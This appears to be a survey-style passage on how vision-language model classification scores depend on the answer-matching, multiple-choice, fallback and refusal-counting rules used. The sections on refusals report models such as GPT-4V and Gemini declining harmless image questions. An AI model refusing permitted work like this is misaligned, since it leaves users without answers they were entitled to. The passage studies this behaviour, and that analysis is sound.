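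Changing the prompt can also help. Conti and colleagues replaced "object" with a narrower word, as in "What type of flower is in this image?" Across the 13 models and six datasets, correct and specific answers rose by an average of 8.8 points, while wrong but specific answers rose by 3.7. Adding "Be specific" mostly made results worse in their study, but in the later study by Angheben and colleagues, it cut Qwen2.5-VL's generic answers on flowers, food and pets from 39.4% to 22.4% and raised wrong answers only from 15.4% to 16.8%.

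Further training shows the same trade-off. When Angheben and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-VL only for answers at least as specific as the label, generic answers fell to 16.2% but wrong answers rose to 21.5%. When they then rewarded any answer as informative as the model's best of ten attempts at that photograph, generic answers fell further, to 10.7%, and wrong answers stayed at 15.2%. The training used 3,000 photographs of birds, so the improvement on flowers, food and pets probably came from the model more often naming what it already recognised.

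### Partial credit from a class hierarchy

A class hierarchy arranges categories in a tree, from broad to narrow. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues place both the answer and the reference label in such a tree and compare their paths from the top. Hierarchical precision is the fraction of categories on the answer's path that are also on the label's path. Hierarchical recall is the fraction of categories on the label's path that are also on the answer's path. Precision falls when the answer contains false information, and recall falls when it leaves information out.

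Suppose the reference label is "albatross" and its path is animal, bird, seabird, albatross.

| Answer | Categories on both paths | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "albatross" | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "gull" | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "bird" | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

The harmonic mean of precision and recall ranks the false answer "gull" above the true answer "bird". In the paper's own examples, a true answer scores only slightly higher than a false one. "A mode of transport" for a train has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.86, while the name of a French castle for Stirling Castle gets 0.83 on all three measures. It therefore helps to look at precision separately if the main aim is to avoid false labels. The credit also depends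 on how many levels each branch of the tree has, which can be quite arbitrary.

Partial credit changed the ranking when Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested eight older models on 6,000 photographs of animals, plants and other species. LLaVA came last by exact match but had high hierarchical precision, because its answers were often general and rarely wrong. GPT-4 came first by exact match, but Qwen-VL-Chat scored higher on precision and on the harmonic mean, because GPT-4 gave more specific names and more of them were wrong.

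Angheben and colleagues award partial credit without building a tree. Their judge gives each answer one of six grades, and every grade except "wrong" earns points for specificity.

| Grade | Example | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "blue-winged warbler" for "golden-winged warbler" | Excluded |
| Abstain | "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| Generic | "dog" for "samoyed" | 0.50 |
| Less specific | "warbler" for "golden-winged warbler" | 0.75 |
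| Specific | "Panthera leo" for "lion" | 1.00 |
| More specific | "samoyed" for "dog" | 1.00 |

A model's correctness is the share of its answers that are not wrong, and its specificity is the average score of those answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. If a model always answered "car" or "aircraft" and the judge graded every answer as generic, its correctness would be 1.00, its specificity 0.50, and its overall score 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 that Qwen2.5-VL 7B achieved on cars and aircraft.

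### Refusals and hedges under a judge

This definition of correctness gives full credit for refusing. The prompt allowed the models to answer "None". InternVL2.5 8B declined to answer for 30.2% of the Food101 photographs, compared with 2.0% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Scores under other rules can be calculated from the published grades.

| Treatment of refusals on Food101 | InternVL2.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
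|---|---|---|
| Counted as not wrong (published correctness) | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| Left out | 84.7% | 86.5% |
| Counted as wrong | 59.2% | 84.9% |

InternVL2.5 leads only if refusals count as not wrong. Qwen2.5-VL also leads on the harmonic mean, by 0.77 to 0.63, because refusals lower specificity. A model that refused every photograph would have perfect correctness but an overall score of 0.40.

The judge's instructions are much harsher on hedged answers. An answer that lists several options counts as wrong, and the judge's prompt gives the example "robin or cardinal" for the label "bird". That answer scores lower than "I don't know", even though both options are birds. The rule stops a model from earning credit by listing guesses, but an answer that named two kinds of albatross for "albatross" would also fail. Misspelled answers count as wrong too, so the "wrong" grade includes both false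 answers and some whose only fault is spelling.

### Checks against human judgement

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues checked their automatic mapping by hand. They assigned each of 416 different answers about species photographs to the best place in a tree of 10,000 species and the groups that contain them. For example, "This is a bird" belongs at "birds". They then counted how often each method chose the same place they had.

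| Method | Same place as the human choice |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 17.5% |
| Sentence-BERT | 20.0% |
| CLIP text encoder | 30.3% |
| CLIP text encoder with string rules | 47.1% |

The best method first searches the answer for category names and uses CLIP to help choose among the candidates. Its choice differed from the human one more than half the time, though it was often close, with a harmonic mean of 0.80. Matching answers to 1,000 mostly familiar ImageNet classes should be easier, so these error rates don't apply to the tests by Kisel and colleagues. But they show that a method that seems reasonable can misplace many answers.

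This check covered only encoders and string rules, so judge models' agreement with people has to be measured separately. The judge used by Conti and colleagues probably did not always agree with people. It accepted 84.4% of LLaVA-OneVision 7B's answers on Stanford Cars, though none or almost none contained the full class name. But it never accepted any model's answer for two cat breeds, the Birman and the Egyptian Mau. Several of the 13 models almost never named a breed, so they must often have answered "cat". A person who accepted "car" for a particular model of car would presumably accept "cat" for a Birman. The small judge may not have known that these breeds are cats, or it may have applied a stricter standard to pets than to cars.

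## Multiple choice and random guesses for missing answers

Testers who turn classification into multiple-choice questions don't need encoders or judges, because the program only has to find a letter. Researchers have converted other visual questions for the same reason. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that scoring free answers by shared words and phrases fails to handle nuances of meaning and differences in format. Multiple choice also nearly eliminates answers outside the list, but it makes the task much easier, and some responses still contain no readable letter.

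### Twenty-six options

In *Revisiting MLLMs*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried two other formats before choosing multiple choice. When they asked open questions, models such as LLaVA-OneVision tended to name common things, such as "person" where the ImageNet label was "bikini". Listing every ImageNet class name in the prompt took more than 10,000 tokens, too many for older models. Newer models could process the list but often wrote long answers, which people or another model would have had to grade. Liu, Xiao and colleagues therefore gave each photograph 26 options lettered A to Z, consisting of the correct class and 25 others drawn at random.

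CLIP-type models chose among the same 26 classes. On ImageNet, the open model Qwen2-VL scored 97.4%, SigLIP 97.7% and OpenAI's CLIP 96.3%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the newest multimodal models had caught up, contrary to the earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues. Qwen2-VL was newer than the models Zhang and colleagues tested, but the multiple-choice format also narrows the gaps. LLaVA-1.5 trailed CLIP by 20 points with 26 options, compared with 52 points when it wrote free answers and CLIP chose among all 1,000 classes.

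Liu and colleagues also varied the number of options for Qwen2-VL. The table gives the share of questions it got wrong.

| Options | Errors on ImageNet | Errors on Food101 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 26 | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Qwen2-VL made five times as many errors on ImageNet with 26 options as with four, although they call the loss of accuracy slight. They then replaced the random wrong options with the 25 class names closest to the correct one according to BERT, an older text encoder. On ImageNet, this lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by only 2.3 points, CLIP's by 2.2 and SigLIP's by 1.5. On Food101, no model lost more than 0.8 points.

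The paper doesn't report how many answers had no readable letter, which makes some of its other results harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.5's language model, Vicuna, with the newer Qwen2, average accuracy on four general datasets rose from 75.3% to 86.0%. They attribute the gain to Qwen2's better knowledge of the categories. As evidence, they gave both language models written descriptions of the photographs instead of the photographs, and Qwen2 picked the right ImageNet class for 90.7% of them and Vicuna for 70.7%. But this test also required a letter from A to Z, so it can't separate knowledge of the categories from skill at answering in the required form.

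Technical faults unrelated to object recognition can also lower a multiple-choice score. A setting that fed more image detail to a Vicuna-based model reduced its average from 78.8% to 58.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to input that exceeded Vicuna's length limit and was cut off.

### Harder wrong options

Kisel and colleagues gave four options for each photograph in their sample of 625, and repeated each test with the options in different orders. They chose the three wrong options at random, by how close their names were to the correct name according to BERT, or from the classes that EVA-02, the conventional classifier, tends to confuse with the correct one. The last column gives strict accuracy on the same photographs with all 1,000 names in the prompt. All figures use the original labels.

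| Model | Random options | Similar names | EVA-02's confusions | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.62% | 95.86% | 90.66% | 74.69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.34% | 93.13% | 85.80% | 64.16% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.64% | 92.68% | 83.72% | 63.68% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.28% | 88.59% | 79.93% | 42.56% |

When the wrong options are random, the best and worst models score less than half a point apart, and InternVL3.5 is nominally level with GPT-4o. GPT-4o leads InternVL3.5 by 11 points and LLaVA-OneVision by 32 when the models get the full list. A four-option test with random wrong answers therefore can't rank these models.

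Options with similar names make the questions harder, but the effect varies by class. The names closest to "computer keyboard" according to BERT are "typewriter keyboard", "keyboard space bar" and "laptop computer", which could all be mistaken for it in a photograph. For "lens cap", the closest names are three other caps that look quite different. Options based on EVA-02's confusions, which depend on appearance, lower GPT-4o's score by more than twice as many points as options with similar names do.

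Similar names lowered the scores of these four models by between 3.8 and 10.7 points, compared with 2.3 points for Qwen2-VL in the earlier study. Kisel and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues ran their test only once and gave no confidence intervals. This explains little of the difference, because the ImageNet test had 50,000 photographs and chance could account for only a few tenths of a point. The different starting points matter more. Qwen2-VL had already lost 2.1 points when the number of random options rose from four to 26, so its total loss from four random options to 26 similar ones was 4.4 points.

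The two results are still hard to reconcile, because Qwen3-VL, a newer and much larger model, scored 93.1% against three similar names, while Qwen2-VL scored 95.1% against 25. Differences in the photographs, class names and prompts may explain this.

### Information lost with the written answer

Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens" for the lens-cap photograph when it had the full list of classes. If the only options were "lens cap" and three random classes, a model that recognized only the lens would probably still choose "lens cap" because it would be the closest option. The multiple-choice score would count this as correct, and the tester would not learn which object the model had identified as the main one.

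The format also hides faulty labels. Annotators had rejected the original label for 88 of the 625 photographs, including 33 that fit no ImageNet class. In the test with random options, the four choices for each of these 88 photographs included the rejected label and no valid one. GPT-4o still agreed with the original labels 99.62% of the time, or on all but two or three photographs per run, so it must have chosen a rejected label about 85 times or more in a typical run. The prompt required a letter and included no option for "none of these".

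Kisel and colleagues also ran a version in which the options were the original label, the corrected label and two random classes. For 36 photographs, annotators had found exactly one valid label, which differed from the original. GPT-4o chose the valid label for these about 52% of the time. The group is small, but the result suggests that the near-perfect score with random options is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o would have given the original label unprompted.

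The options can reveal the answer. *It is time to move on from MCQs*, a blog post by researchers about their own paper, reports that models can reach high accuracy from the choices alone, even on MMMU-Pro, a test that is supposed to require images. Wrong options picked at random from the ImageNet classes shouldn't provide such clues, but wrong options with names similar to the correct one might. In the keyboard example, "computer keyboard" is the only option that shares a word with each of the other three. A tester can measure this effect by running the same questions without the photographs.

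### When the program finds no letter

A model asked for one letter may still write a sentence, refuse or name two options. What happens next depends on the scoring program.

MMBench, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, first tries to match answers with a program, then sends any the program can't match to a GPT model acting as judge. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule and also adopts it.

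VLMEvalKit, an open-source toolkit that runs many models on many benchmarks, offers a similar procedure. According to *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the program first looks for an exact match with an option's letter or text. If it finds none, a language model picks the option closest in meaning. The toolkit's *Quickstart* guide says that it uses exact matching alone unless the user has set up access to a judge model. Two people can therefore get different scores for the same answers because only one of them has an API key. The project's front page states that VLMEvalKit provides results from both methods, which lets readers see how much the judge adds.

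Each step can produce errors. The guide describes exact matching as finding strings such as "A", "B" or "C" in the output, but "A" is also an English word, so a program that did only this would count "A bottle cap" as option A. A judge that must choose the closest option may assign one to a refusal, just as a text encoder maps "I don't know" to a class.

The same toolkit uses random fallback for CMMMU, a Chinese counterpart of the college-level question set MMMU (Yue, 2024). In a posted copy of VLMEvalKit's *cmmmu.py*, the function for multiple-choice answers looks for option letters and then for the text of the options. If it finds neither, it returns a random option. A disabled line just below would have returned an empty answer instead. If the function finds several options, it picks the one that occurs most often. A response that mentions "bottle cap" three times to rule it out and gives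 "lens cap" once as its answer could therefore count as "bottle cap".

The guide to MMMU lets users either submit full responses for the MMMU script to parse or extract the answers themselves and submit only the letters. Users who extract the answers can choose how to treat unreadable ones, so published MMMU scores may reflect different rules.

MindSpeed MM, a toolkit for training and testing multimodal models, records an answer as option Z if exact matching fails. This placeholder is normally wrong, but Z is a real option among the 26 that Liu and colleagues used, so there it would be right about once in 26 questions, as often as a random guess. The same code, in *string utils*, accepts an option's text only if exactly one option appears in the answer, so "a lens cap or a bottle cap" also becomes Z.

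*MMCR* (Tian, 2025), a benchmark of reasoning across several sources, describes a similar search for exactly one letter, then exactly one option text. If both searches fail, the program returns "false", sometimes even when the model's reasoning was correct.

| Program | If the first search finds no option |
|---|---|
| MMBench's procedure | A judge model chooses |
| VLMEvalKit with a judge | The judge picks the closest option |
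| VLMEvalKit without a judge | No second attempt |
| VLMEvalKit's CMMMU code | A random option replaces the answer |
| MindSpeed MM, exact matching | Placeholder Z, normally wrong |
| MMCR's rules | "False", an extraction failure |
| MMMU with the user's own parser | The user decides |

The denominator can vary too. FlagEvalMM, which adapts MMMU's scoring code, divides the number of correct answers by the number of answers in the results file. Unreadable answers stay in the denominator. But if a company's filter blocked a request and the script saved no entry for it, the question would not be counted, and the result would move towards answered-only accuracy.

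### The credit for unreadable answers

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to 1,000 questions are unreadable, the same share as model B's non-answers in the earlier example. If a random guess replaces each unreadable answer, the credit the model gets from these guesses depends on the number of options per question.

| Options per question | Expected correct guesses | Added to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
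| 2 | 100 | 10 points |
| 4 | 50 | 5 points |
| 26 | 7.7 | 0.8 points |

These figures are averages, and with four options the credit would vary between about 3.8 and 6.2 points in most runs. The same responses could therefore get noticeably different scores unless the program fixed its random draws. In a benchmark of 100 questions, the variation would be about three times as large.

Random guesses add the most credit in tests with few options, where a poor score would otherwise reveal a problem. BLIP-2's 14.3% on two-class questions was so far below chance that it pointed to a large number of unmatched answers. If a program had replaced those answers with random picks, BLIP-2 would have scored about 50% or more and seemed barely able to tell the classes apart. Even a model that produced only empty strings would score 50% with two options and 25% with four.

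Duan and colleagues describe a stricter method that limits such credit. In circular evaluation, the program asks a four-option question four times, shifting the options by one place each time. The question counts as correct only if the model gets all four versions right. Random guessing would succeed on one question in 256 on average, and a model that always answered "A" would never succeed.

Circular evaluation also makes the treatment of non-answers more important, because one unreadable answer can make a model fail a question that it got right the other three times. Suppose a model recognises everything, but 20% of its answers are unreadable, independently of one another. Only 41% of its questions will have four readable answers, so it scores 41% if unreadable answers count as wrong. Replacing them with random guesses raises the score to 52%. If the same 20% of questions fail in all four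 versions instead, the model scores 80.0% without random guesses and 80.1% with them. The overall rate of unreadable answers is 20% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

### When no option is correct

All of these rules assume that one of the options is right. Miyai and colleagues tested what models do when this isn't true. They took questions from MMBench, removed those that GPT-4 could answer without the image, and made 2,095 unsolvable questions of three kinds:

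- In 820 questions, they deleted the correct option.
- In 919, they replaced all the options with those of an unrelated question.
- In 356, they replaced the image with an unrelated one.

For the first two kinds, a response counts as correct if it amounts to "none of the above" or "I cannot answer", or if it names the correct option that the researchers had deleted. For the third, the response must state that the image is irrelevant or that the model cannot answer. GPT-4o mini identifies these responses.

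When the correct option is missing, "I cannot answer" is a correct response, but none of the usual counting rules would give it credit. Strict accuracy counts it as an error, answered-only accuracy ignores it, and random fallback replaces it with a randomly chosen option, which is certain to be wrong.

A model could do well on unsolvable questions by never answering, so the main measure is dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers the original question correctly and withholds an answer to the unsolvable version. The table shows results under circular evaluation for questions with the correct option deleted. The first column gives accuracy on the original questions with a prompt to answer with a letter. The others give dual accuracy with no way to decline, with "None of the above" as an extra option, and with an explicit instruction to choose that option if all others are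 incorrect.

| Model | Original questions | Dual, no way out | Dual, extra option | Dual, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 40B | 91.1% | 43.5% | 55.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 88.7% | 32.2% | 49.0% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 86.0% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 25.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 84.3% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 45.6% | 57.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 56.5% |

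Of these six models, GPT-4V has the lowest accuracy on the original questions but the highest dual accuracy when the prompt offers no way to decline to answer. LLaVA-OneVision answers 86% of the original questions correctly but almost never also withholds an answer when the correct option is removed. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how often current models would choose a wrong option.

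If "None of the above" is an option, a model can withhold an answer by giving a letter that any program can read. Adding this option helped most of these models, but LLaVA-NeXT's dual accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The reason is unclear because Miyai and colleagues also added an instruction to answer directly with the option's letter, which may have encouraged the model to pick one of the ordinary options.

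The scoring also accepts "I cannot answer" whether the model detected that the correct option was missing, failed to interpret the image, or declined because of a company's policy. Dual accuracy excludes models that decline both versions of a question, but it can't show why a model declined only the unsolvable one.

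## Refusals on faces and medical images

A model may recognise what is in a photograph and still decline to name it, because its maker trained it to or because a filter blocked the request. In a test by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on only 0.3% of the ImageNet photographs. Refusals can be far more common when the images show people or medical conditions. In one small medical test, one chatbot refused a quarter of the images and another refused all of them.

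### GPT-4V and questions about people

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, is an early example. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company's safety report on the model, lists three kinds of request about people that GPT-4V refuses:

- Identity, such as who a person is or whether two pictures show the same person.
- Sensitive traits, such as age and race.
- Ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the image can't support, such as what job a woman has.

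In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and its accuracy on these requests was 0%. The 0% reflects a refusal policy and doesn't show whether the model could recognise anyone. OpenAI also measured how accurately GPT-4V recognised gender, race and age, and made it refuse most such requests because of the possible harm. In the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI leaves open whether models should infer emotions from pictures of people.

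The wording of refusals varied too. OpenAI wanted short ones, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", but after further training only half of the refusals to make ungrounded inferences met its standard for style. A scoring program that looks for one stock phrase could therefore miss many refusals.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, gave GPT-4V 20 items from each of eight datasets and graded the answers by hand. Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, outscored GPT-4V on only one dataset, GQA, which asks about everyday photographs. GPT-4V got 11 of the GQA questions right and 5 wrong, and refused to answer 4, while Qwen-VL-Chat got 15 right. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's lower score to the refusals.

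GPT-4V refused four of the 20 questions, which capped its strict accuracy at 80%. Its strict accuracy was 55%, and its answered-only accuracy was 69%. If it had answered all four refused questions correctly, it would have reached 75% and tied with Qwen-VL-Chat. The refusals can explain the whole gap only in that case, and with 20 questions, some of the gap could be chance.

Automatic scoring lowered GPT-4V's result more than the refusals did. Exact matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently, accepted only 2 of its 20 answers, compared with 11 when the answers were scored by hand.

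GPT-4V also scored 16 out of 20 on GQA when the prompt began with three worked examples. If it had still refused the same four questions, it would have had to answer the other 16 correctly. The examples may therefore have reduced refusals as well as errors, but the published results don't include a refusal count for this run.

To study the refusals further, Wu, Wang and colleagues picked out GQA questions that contained words related to gender, race or age.

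| Questions with words about | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gender | 10 of 20 |
| Race | 4 of 11 |
| Age | 4 of 25 |

Eight of the ten refused gender questions asked directly for a person's gender, and those refusals are expected under OpenAI's policy. Other refusals are harder to explain. GPT-4V refused to say which side of a photo a male person was on, but answered a nearly identical question about a female pedestrian. It also refused to say whether an old man appeared to be waiting. Removing every question that the policy forbids would therefore still leave refusals on some harmless ones.

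### Asking again after a refusal

Lian, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V with Emotion*, tested GPT-4V on 21 datasets of emotion and sentiment, which included faces, artworks, tweets and video. OpenAI's filter often blocked their requests, apparently because the images showed people or violence. The prompts for pictures of people told the model to ignore identity, but this didn't prevent all the refusals, so the researchers also used a retry procedure:

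1. Send 20 images, or 6 videos, in one request.
2. If the filter blocks the request or the response has the wrong number of labels, send it again, up to a set limit.
3. If it keeps failing, split the batch in half and repeat the procedure with each half, down to single images if necessary.

Some images failed at first but passed unchanged on a later attempt. Splitting a batch also recovers images that the filter would have accepted on their own. If each image had an independent 2% chance of triggering the filter, about a third of batches of 20 would contain at least one such image, and every image in those batches would be blocked.

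The number of retries affects accuracy as much as the rule for counting non-answers does. Suppose model B's 200 non-answers in the earlier example came from a filter that randomly blocks each image with 20% probability, and B is right on 82.5% of the images that get through.

| Attempts allowed | Expected non-answers | Coverage | Strict accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80.0% | 66.0% |
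| 2 | 40 | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 99.2% | 81.8% |

Model A answers every image on the first attempt and scores 70.0%. It scores higher than Model B if the tester allows one attempt and lower if the tester allows two, even though both models and the rule for non-answers stay the same.

Retrying replaces an assumption about the missing answer with a real answer, and an ordinary user could also try again. But it gives B up to three attempts while A gets only one, so A's 300 wrong answers remain wrong even if another attempt would have corrected some of them. And if a model refuses because its confidence is low, retrying until it answers produces guesses, and the final coverage figure doesn't show that it refused at first.

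Retrying also does little for a model that refuses the same image every time, as an open model usually will at temperature zero. Retrying therefore favours a service with an erratic filter over such a model, even if both refuse equally often on the first attempt.

Lian and colleagues don't report how many images GPT-4V still refused when sent one at a time, or how they scored those images. In their published procedure, an image that fails when sent alone gets no stored result. A program could later count that image as an error or leave it out.

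Retrying a batch can also change the labels of images that the filter had not blocked. When Lian and colleagues ran GPT-4V ten times on a set of 436 faces, its best and worst runs differed by 4.6 percentage points.

### Two accuracies for the same faces

One of the 21 datasets was RAF-DB, whose test set has 3,068 photographs of faces, each with one of seven expressions. Lian and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.8%. *GPT4Vis* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports 68.7% for the same API model, gpt-4-vision-preview, on the same number of RAF-DB photographs. Both prompts asked the model to act as an expert on facial expressions and rank the listed categories, but the tests differed in other ways.

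| | Lian and colleagues | Wu, Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RAF-DB | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Photographs per request | 20, or fewer after splitting | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore identity | Yes | No |
| Requests repeated after a refusal | Yes | Not described |
| File names | No anonymising described | Replaced with codes |
| Number of refusals | Not reported | Not reported |
| Out-of-list answers | No rule described | Left out |

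The difference in batching makes the gap harder to explain. Wu, Yao and colleagues first sent several photographs per request because of OpenAI's daily limits, and got 58.5% accuracy on RAF-DB. The model sometimes skipped a photograph, repeated a prediction or apparently gave one photograph's label to another. Lian and colleagues also used batches but scored 17 points higher. They checked the number of labels, which would catch a skipped photograph but not two swapped labels.

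The prompt could account for a few percentage points. Accuracy on the set of 436 faces fell from 57.2% to 54.3% when Lian and colleagues asked for the most likely expression instead of a ranking. File names can matter much more. Wu, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4V scored 98% on a dataset of textures when the file names contained the class, and about 57% when the names were hidden. They didn't measure this effect on RAF-DB.

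Enough refusals alone could explain the gap. An accuracy of 68.7% on all 3,068 photographs means about 2,108 correct answers. If the model had still refused 288 photographs (9.4%) and these were excluded, the same number of correct answers would give an accuracy of 75.8%. But neither paper reports how many photographs were refused and excluded, so it is unclear whether the gap comes from refusals, batching or the prompt.

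The lower figure isn't strict accuracy either, because Wu, Yao and colleagues excluded predictions that named categories outside the list. They say GPT-4V sometimes made such predictions and that changing the prompt didn't stop it. They also describe refusals by OpenAI's safety system and show three examples: an ImageNet photograph labelled "bikini", a video clip of a leg massage and a video clip of arm wrestling. They don't say how they scored the refusals.

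### Refusals in medical image tests

Medical researchers use both main counting rules. *JMed48k* counts every non-answer as wrong, and so does *Evaluating the Diagnostic and Treatment Capabilities of GPT-4 Vision in Dermatology*, in which GPT-4V failed to give a diagnosis for only one of 54 images. Others leave non-answers out. Four studies publish enough detail to calculate accuracy both ways:

- Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays.
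- Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study*, gave four chatbots 16 images from urology, the field that covers the kidneys and bladder. One task was to name the type of scan, which could be an X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI.
- Sattler, Chetla and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 Omni and ChatGPT-4 Turbo*, tested whether GPT-4o could tell that 1,000 images of skin lesions did not show melanoma.
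- Chetla, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Diagnostic Accuracy of ChatGPT-4 in Identifying Diverse Skin Lesions*, asked GPT-4o to sort 950 images into five kinds of skin lesion.

The table gives both accuracies, most of them calculated from the published counts. MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model, received only the questions, to show how well a system can do without the X-rays.

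| Test | Model | Non-answers | Strict accuracy | Answered-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | MedGemma-27B-text | 251 of 2,548 | 49.8% | 55.3% |
| Chest X-rays | Gemma-4-26B | 57 of 2,548 | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Type of scan | Copilot | 4 of 16 | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| Type of scan | Gemini 1.5 | 16 of 16 | 0% | Undefined |
| Melanoma, open prompt | GPT-4o | 101 of 1,000 | 5.9% | 6.6% |
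| Melanoma, two options | GPT-4o | 2 of 1,000 | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| Five skin lesions, exam prompt | GPT-4o | 5 of 950 | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| Five skin lesions, patient prompt | GPT-4o | 1 of 950 | 35.8% | 35.8% |

The counting rule matters most for Copilot, whose two accuracies differ by 21 points. Gemini answered nothing, so it has no answered-only accuracy. A ranking by that measure would have to leave Gemini out, and readers might not notice that it had been tested.

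Counting the non-answers differently wouldn't change the main result of the melanoma test. Even if all 101 non-answers to the open prompt had been correct, accuracy would be only 16.0%, well below the 25.2% for the prompt with two options. GPT-4o called most of the lesions melanoma under both prompts. Sattler and colleagues classified by hand any responses that leaned towards one diagnosis without giving a letter, so the remaining 101 were probably refusals or answers that leaned neither way. Their table lists false-positive rates of 81.6% and 67.1% for the two prompts. These can't be right, because no image showed melanoma, so the rates would have to be 93.4% and 74.7%. The listed rates match those of the two models in the paper's main test, so they may have been copied by mistake.

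The five-lesion test had too few refusals for the rule on counting them to matter. Chetla and colleagues presented the images as exam questions in one prompt because ChatGPT restricts direct questions about health. But GPT-4o refused five images with that prompt and only one with a prompt that said the image came from a patient. The choice of accuracy measure affects the results far more. The paper reports accuracies of 66% to 80% for the individual classes, but these include credit for correctly saying that an image does not belong to a class. GPT-4o chose the correct class out of five for only about 37% of the images.

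### Scoring a refusal as the worst answer

Yudovich and colleagues also graded how well the chatbots interpreted the 16 urology images, from 1 for a completely incorrect description to 5 for a complete and correct one. Their main comparison of ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot used only the 12 images that all three had interpreted. A second analysis used all 16 and scored each refusal as 1.

Scoring refusals instead of leaving them out changed one of the conclusions. When the images had an arrow pointing to the main finding, chance could easily explain the differences between the three chatbots' scores on the 12 shared images (P = 0.15). With refusals scored as 1, the difference was clear (P = 0.007). The researchers conclude that leaving out refusals understates the practical gap between the chatbots.

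This is a reasonable conclusion for a doctor choosing a tool, but the refusals don't show that Copilot is worse at reading scans, because they were all content-policy messages. The 12 shared images also aren't a neutral sample, because Copilot refused three of the four ultrasound images, which left only one in the main comparison.

The evidence has other limits. One researcher graded every response, knowing which chatbot had written it, and each chatbot had one attempt per image. The tests took place in May 2025 through the chatbots' public websites, and companies have since replaced the models.

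### When declining is the better response

Answering No to every question in the chest X-ray test would score 52.0%. MedGemma-27B-text scores higher than this if its non-answers are left out, but lower if they count as wrong. It could score anywhere from 49.8% to 59.7%, depending on how its non-answers are counted. That range includes the 58.2% scored by MedGemma-1.5-4B, a smaller model that did receive the X-rays.

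The published counts imply that all 251 non-answers came from one group of 696 questions, which ask whether a sentence from a medical report describes the X-ray. MedGemma-27B-text scores 46.1% on this group if non-answers are left out and 29.5% under strict accuracy, which counts them as wrong. The model never received the X-rays, so declining was a sensible response, but strict accuracy penalises it. A model that always answered No without seeing the X-rays would have scored 83%, because the researchers used sentences with a deliberate error in 576 of the 696 questions.

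Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat and asked 1,852 questions about whether a medical finding was present. Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, declined to answer 1,599 times, usually because there was "no chest" in the image. The other two multimodal models that normally used the X-rays chose No whenever they answered.

The researchers used this test to examine the models' behaviour, not to rank them. Under strict accuracy, a model that always answered No about the cat would score 40.5%, because the original X-rays lacked the finding in 750 of the 1,852 cases. Gemma answered only 253 times, so it could score at most 13.7%, even though not answering was the better response.

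### Refusals concentrated in some diagnoses

A low overall refusal rate can hide large differences between classes. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested whether a patient's stated race or sex changed the models' advice on dental X-rays. GPT-5.4 refused 227 of 8,460 requests, or 2.7%. The rate didn't differ significantly by race or sex, but it varied widely with the main problem dentists had marked on the image.

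| Main finding | GPT-5.4 refusals |
|---|---|
| No problem marked | 14.2% |
| Impacted teeth | 5.9% |
| Periapical lesions (at the root tip) | 4.7% |
| Caries (tooth decay) | 1.6% |
| Deep caries | 0.1% |

A tester who used these images for classification and left out the refusals would drop one in seven responses about X-rays with no marked problem, but almost none about deep decay. The remaining set would contain a larger share of diseased teeth than the original. The tester could correct for this separately for each class, as in the earlier example of sharp and blurred images.

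### Refusals that depend on the image and not the request

An image can trigger a refusal even when the request is harmless. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked models to describe images that contained written instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 0.6% of the images with harmless instructions and 70.4% of those with harmful ones. For GPT-5, the rates were 0% and 2.8%, so one model's refusal rate may not hold for its successor. Few photographs in classification tests contain harmful instructions, so these rates don't apply to those tests.

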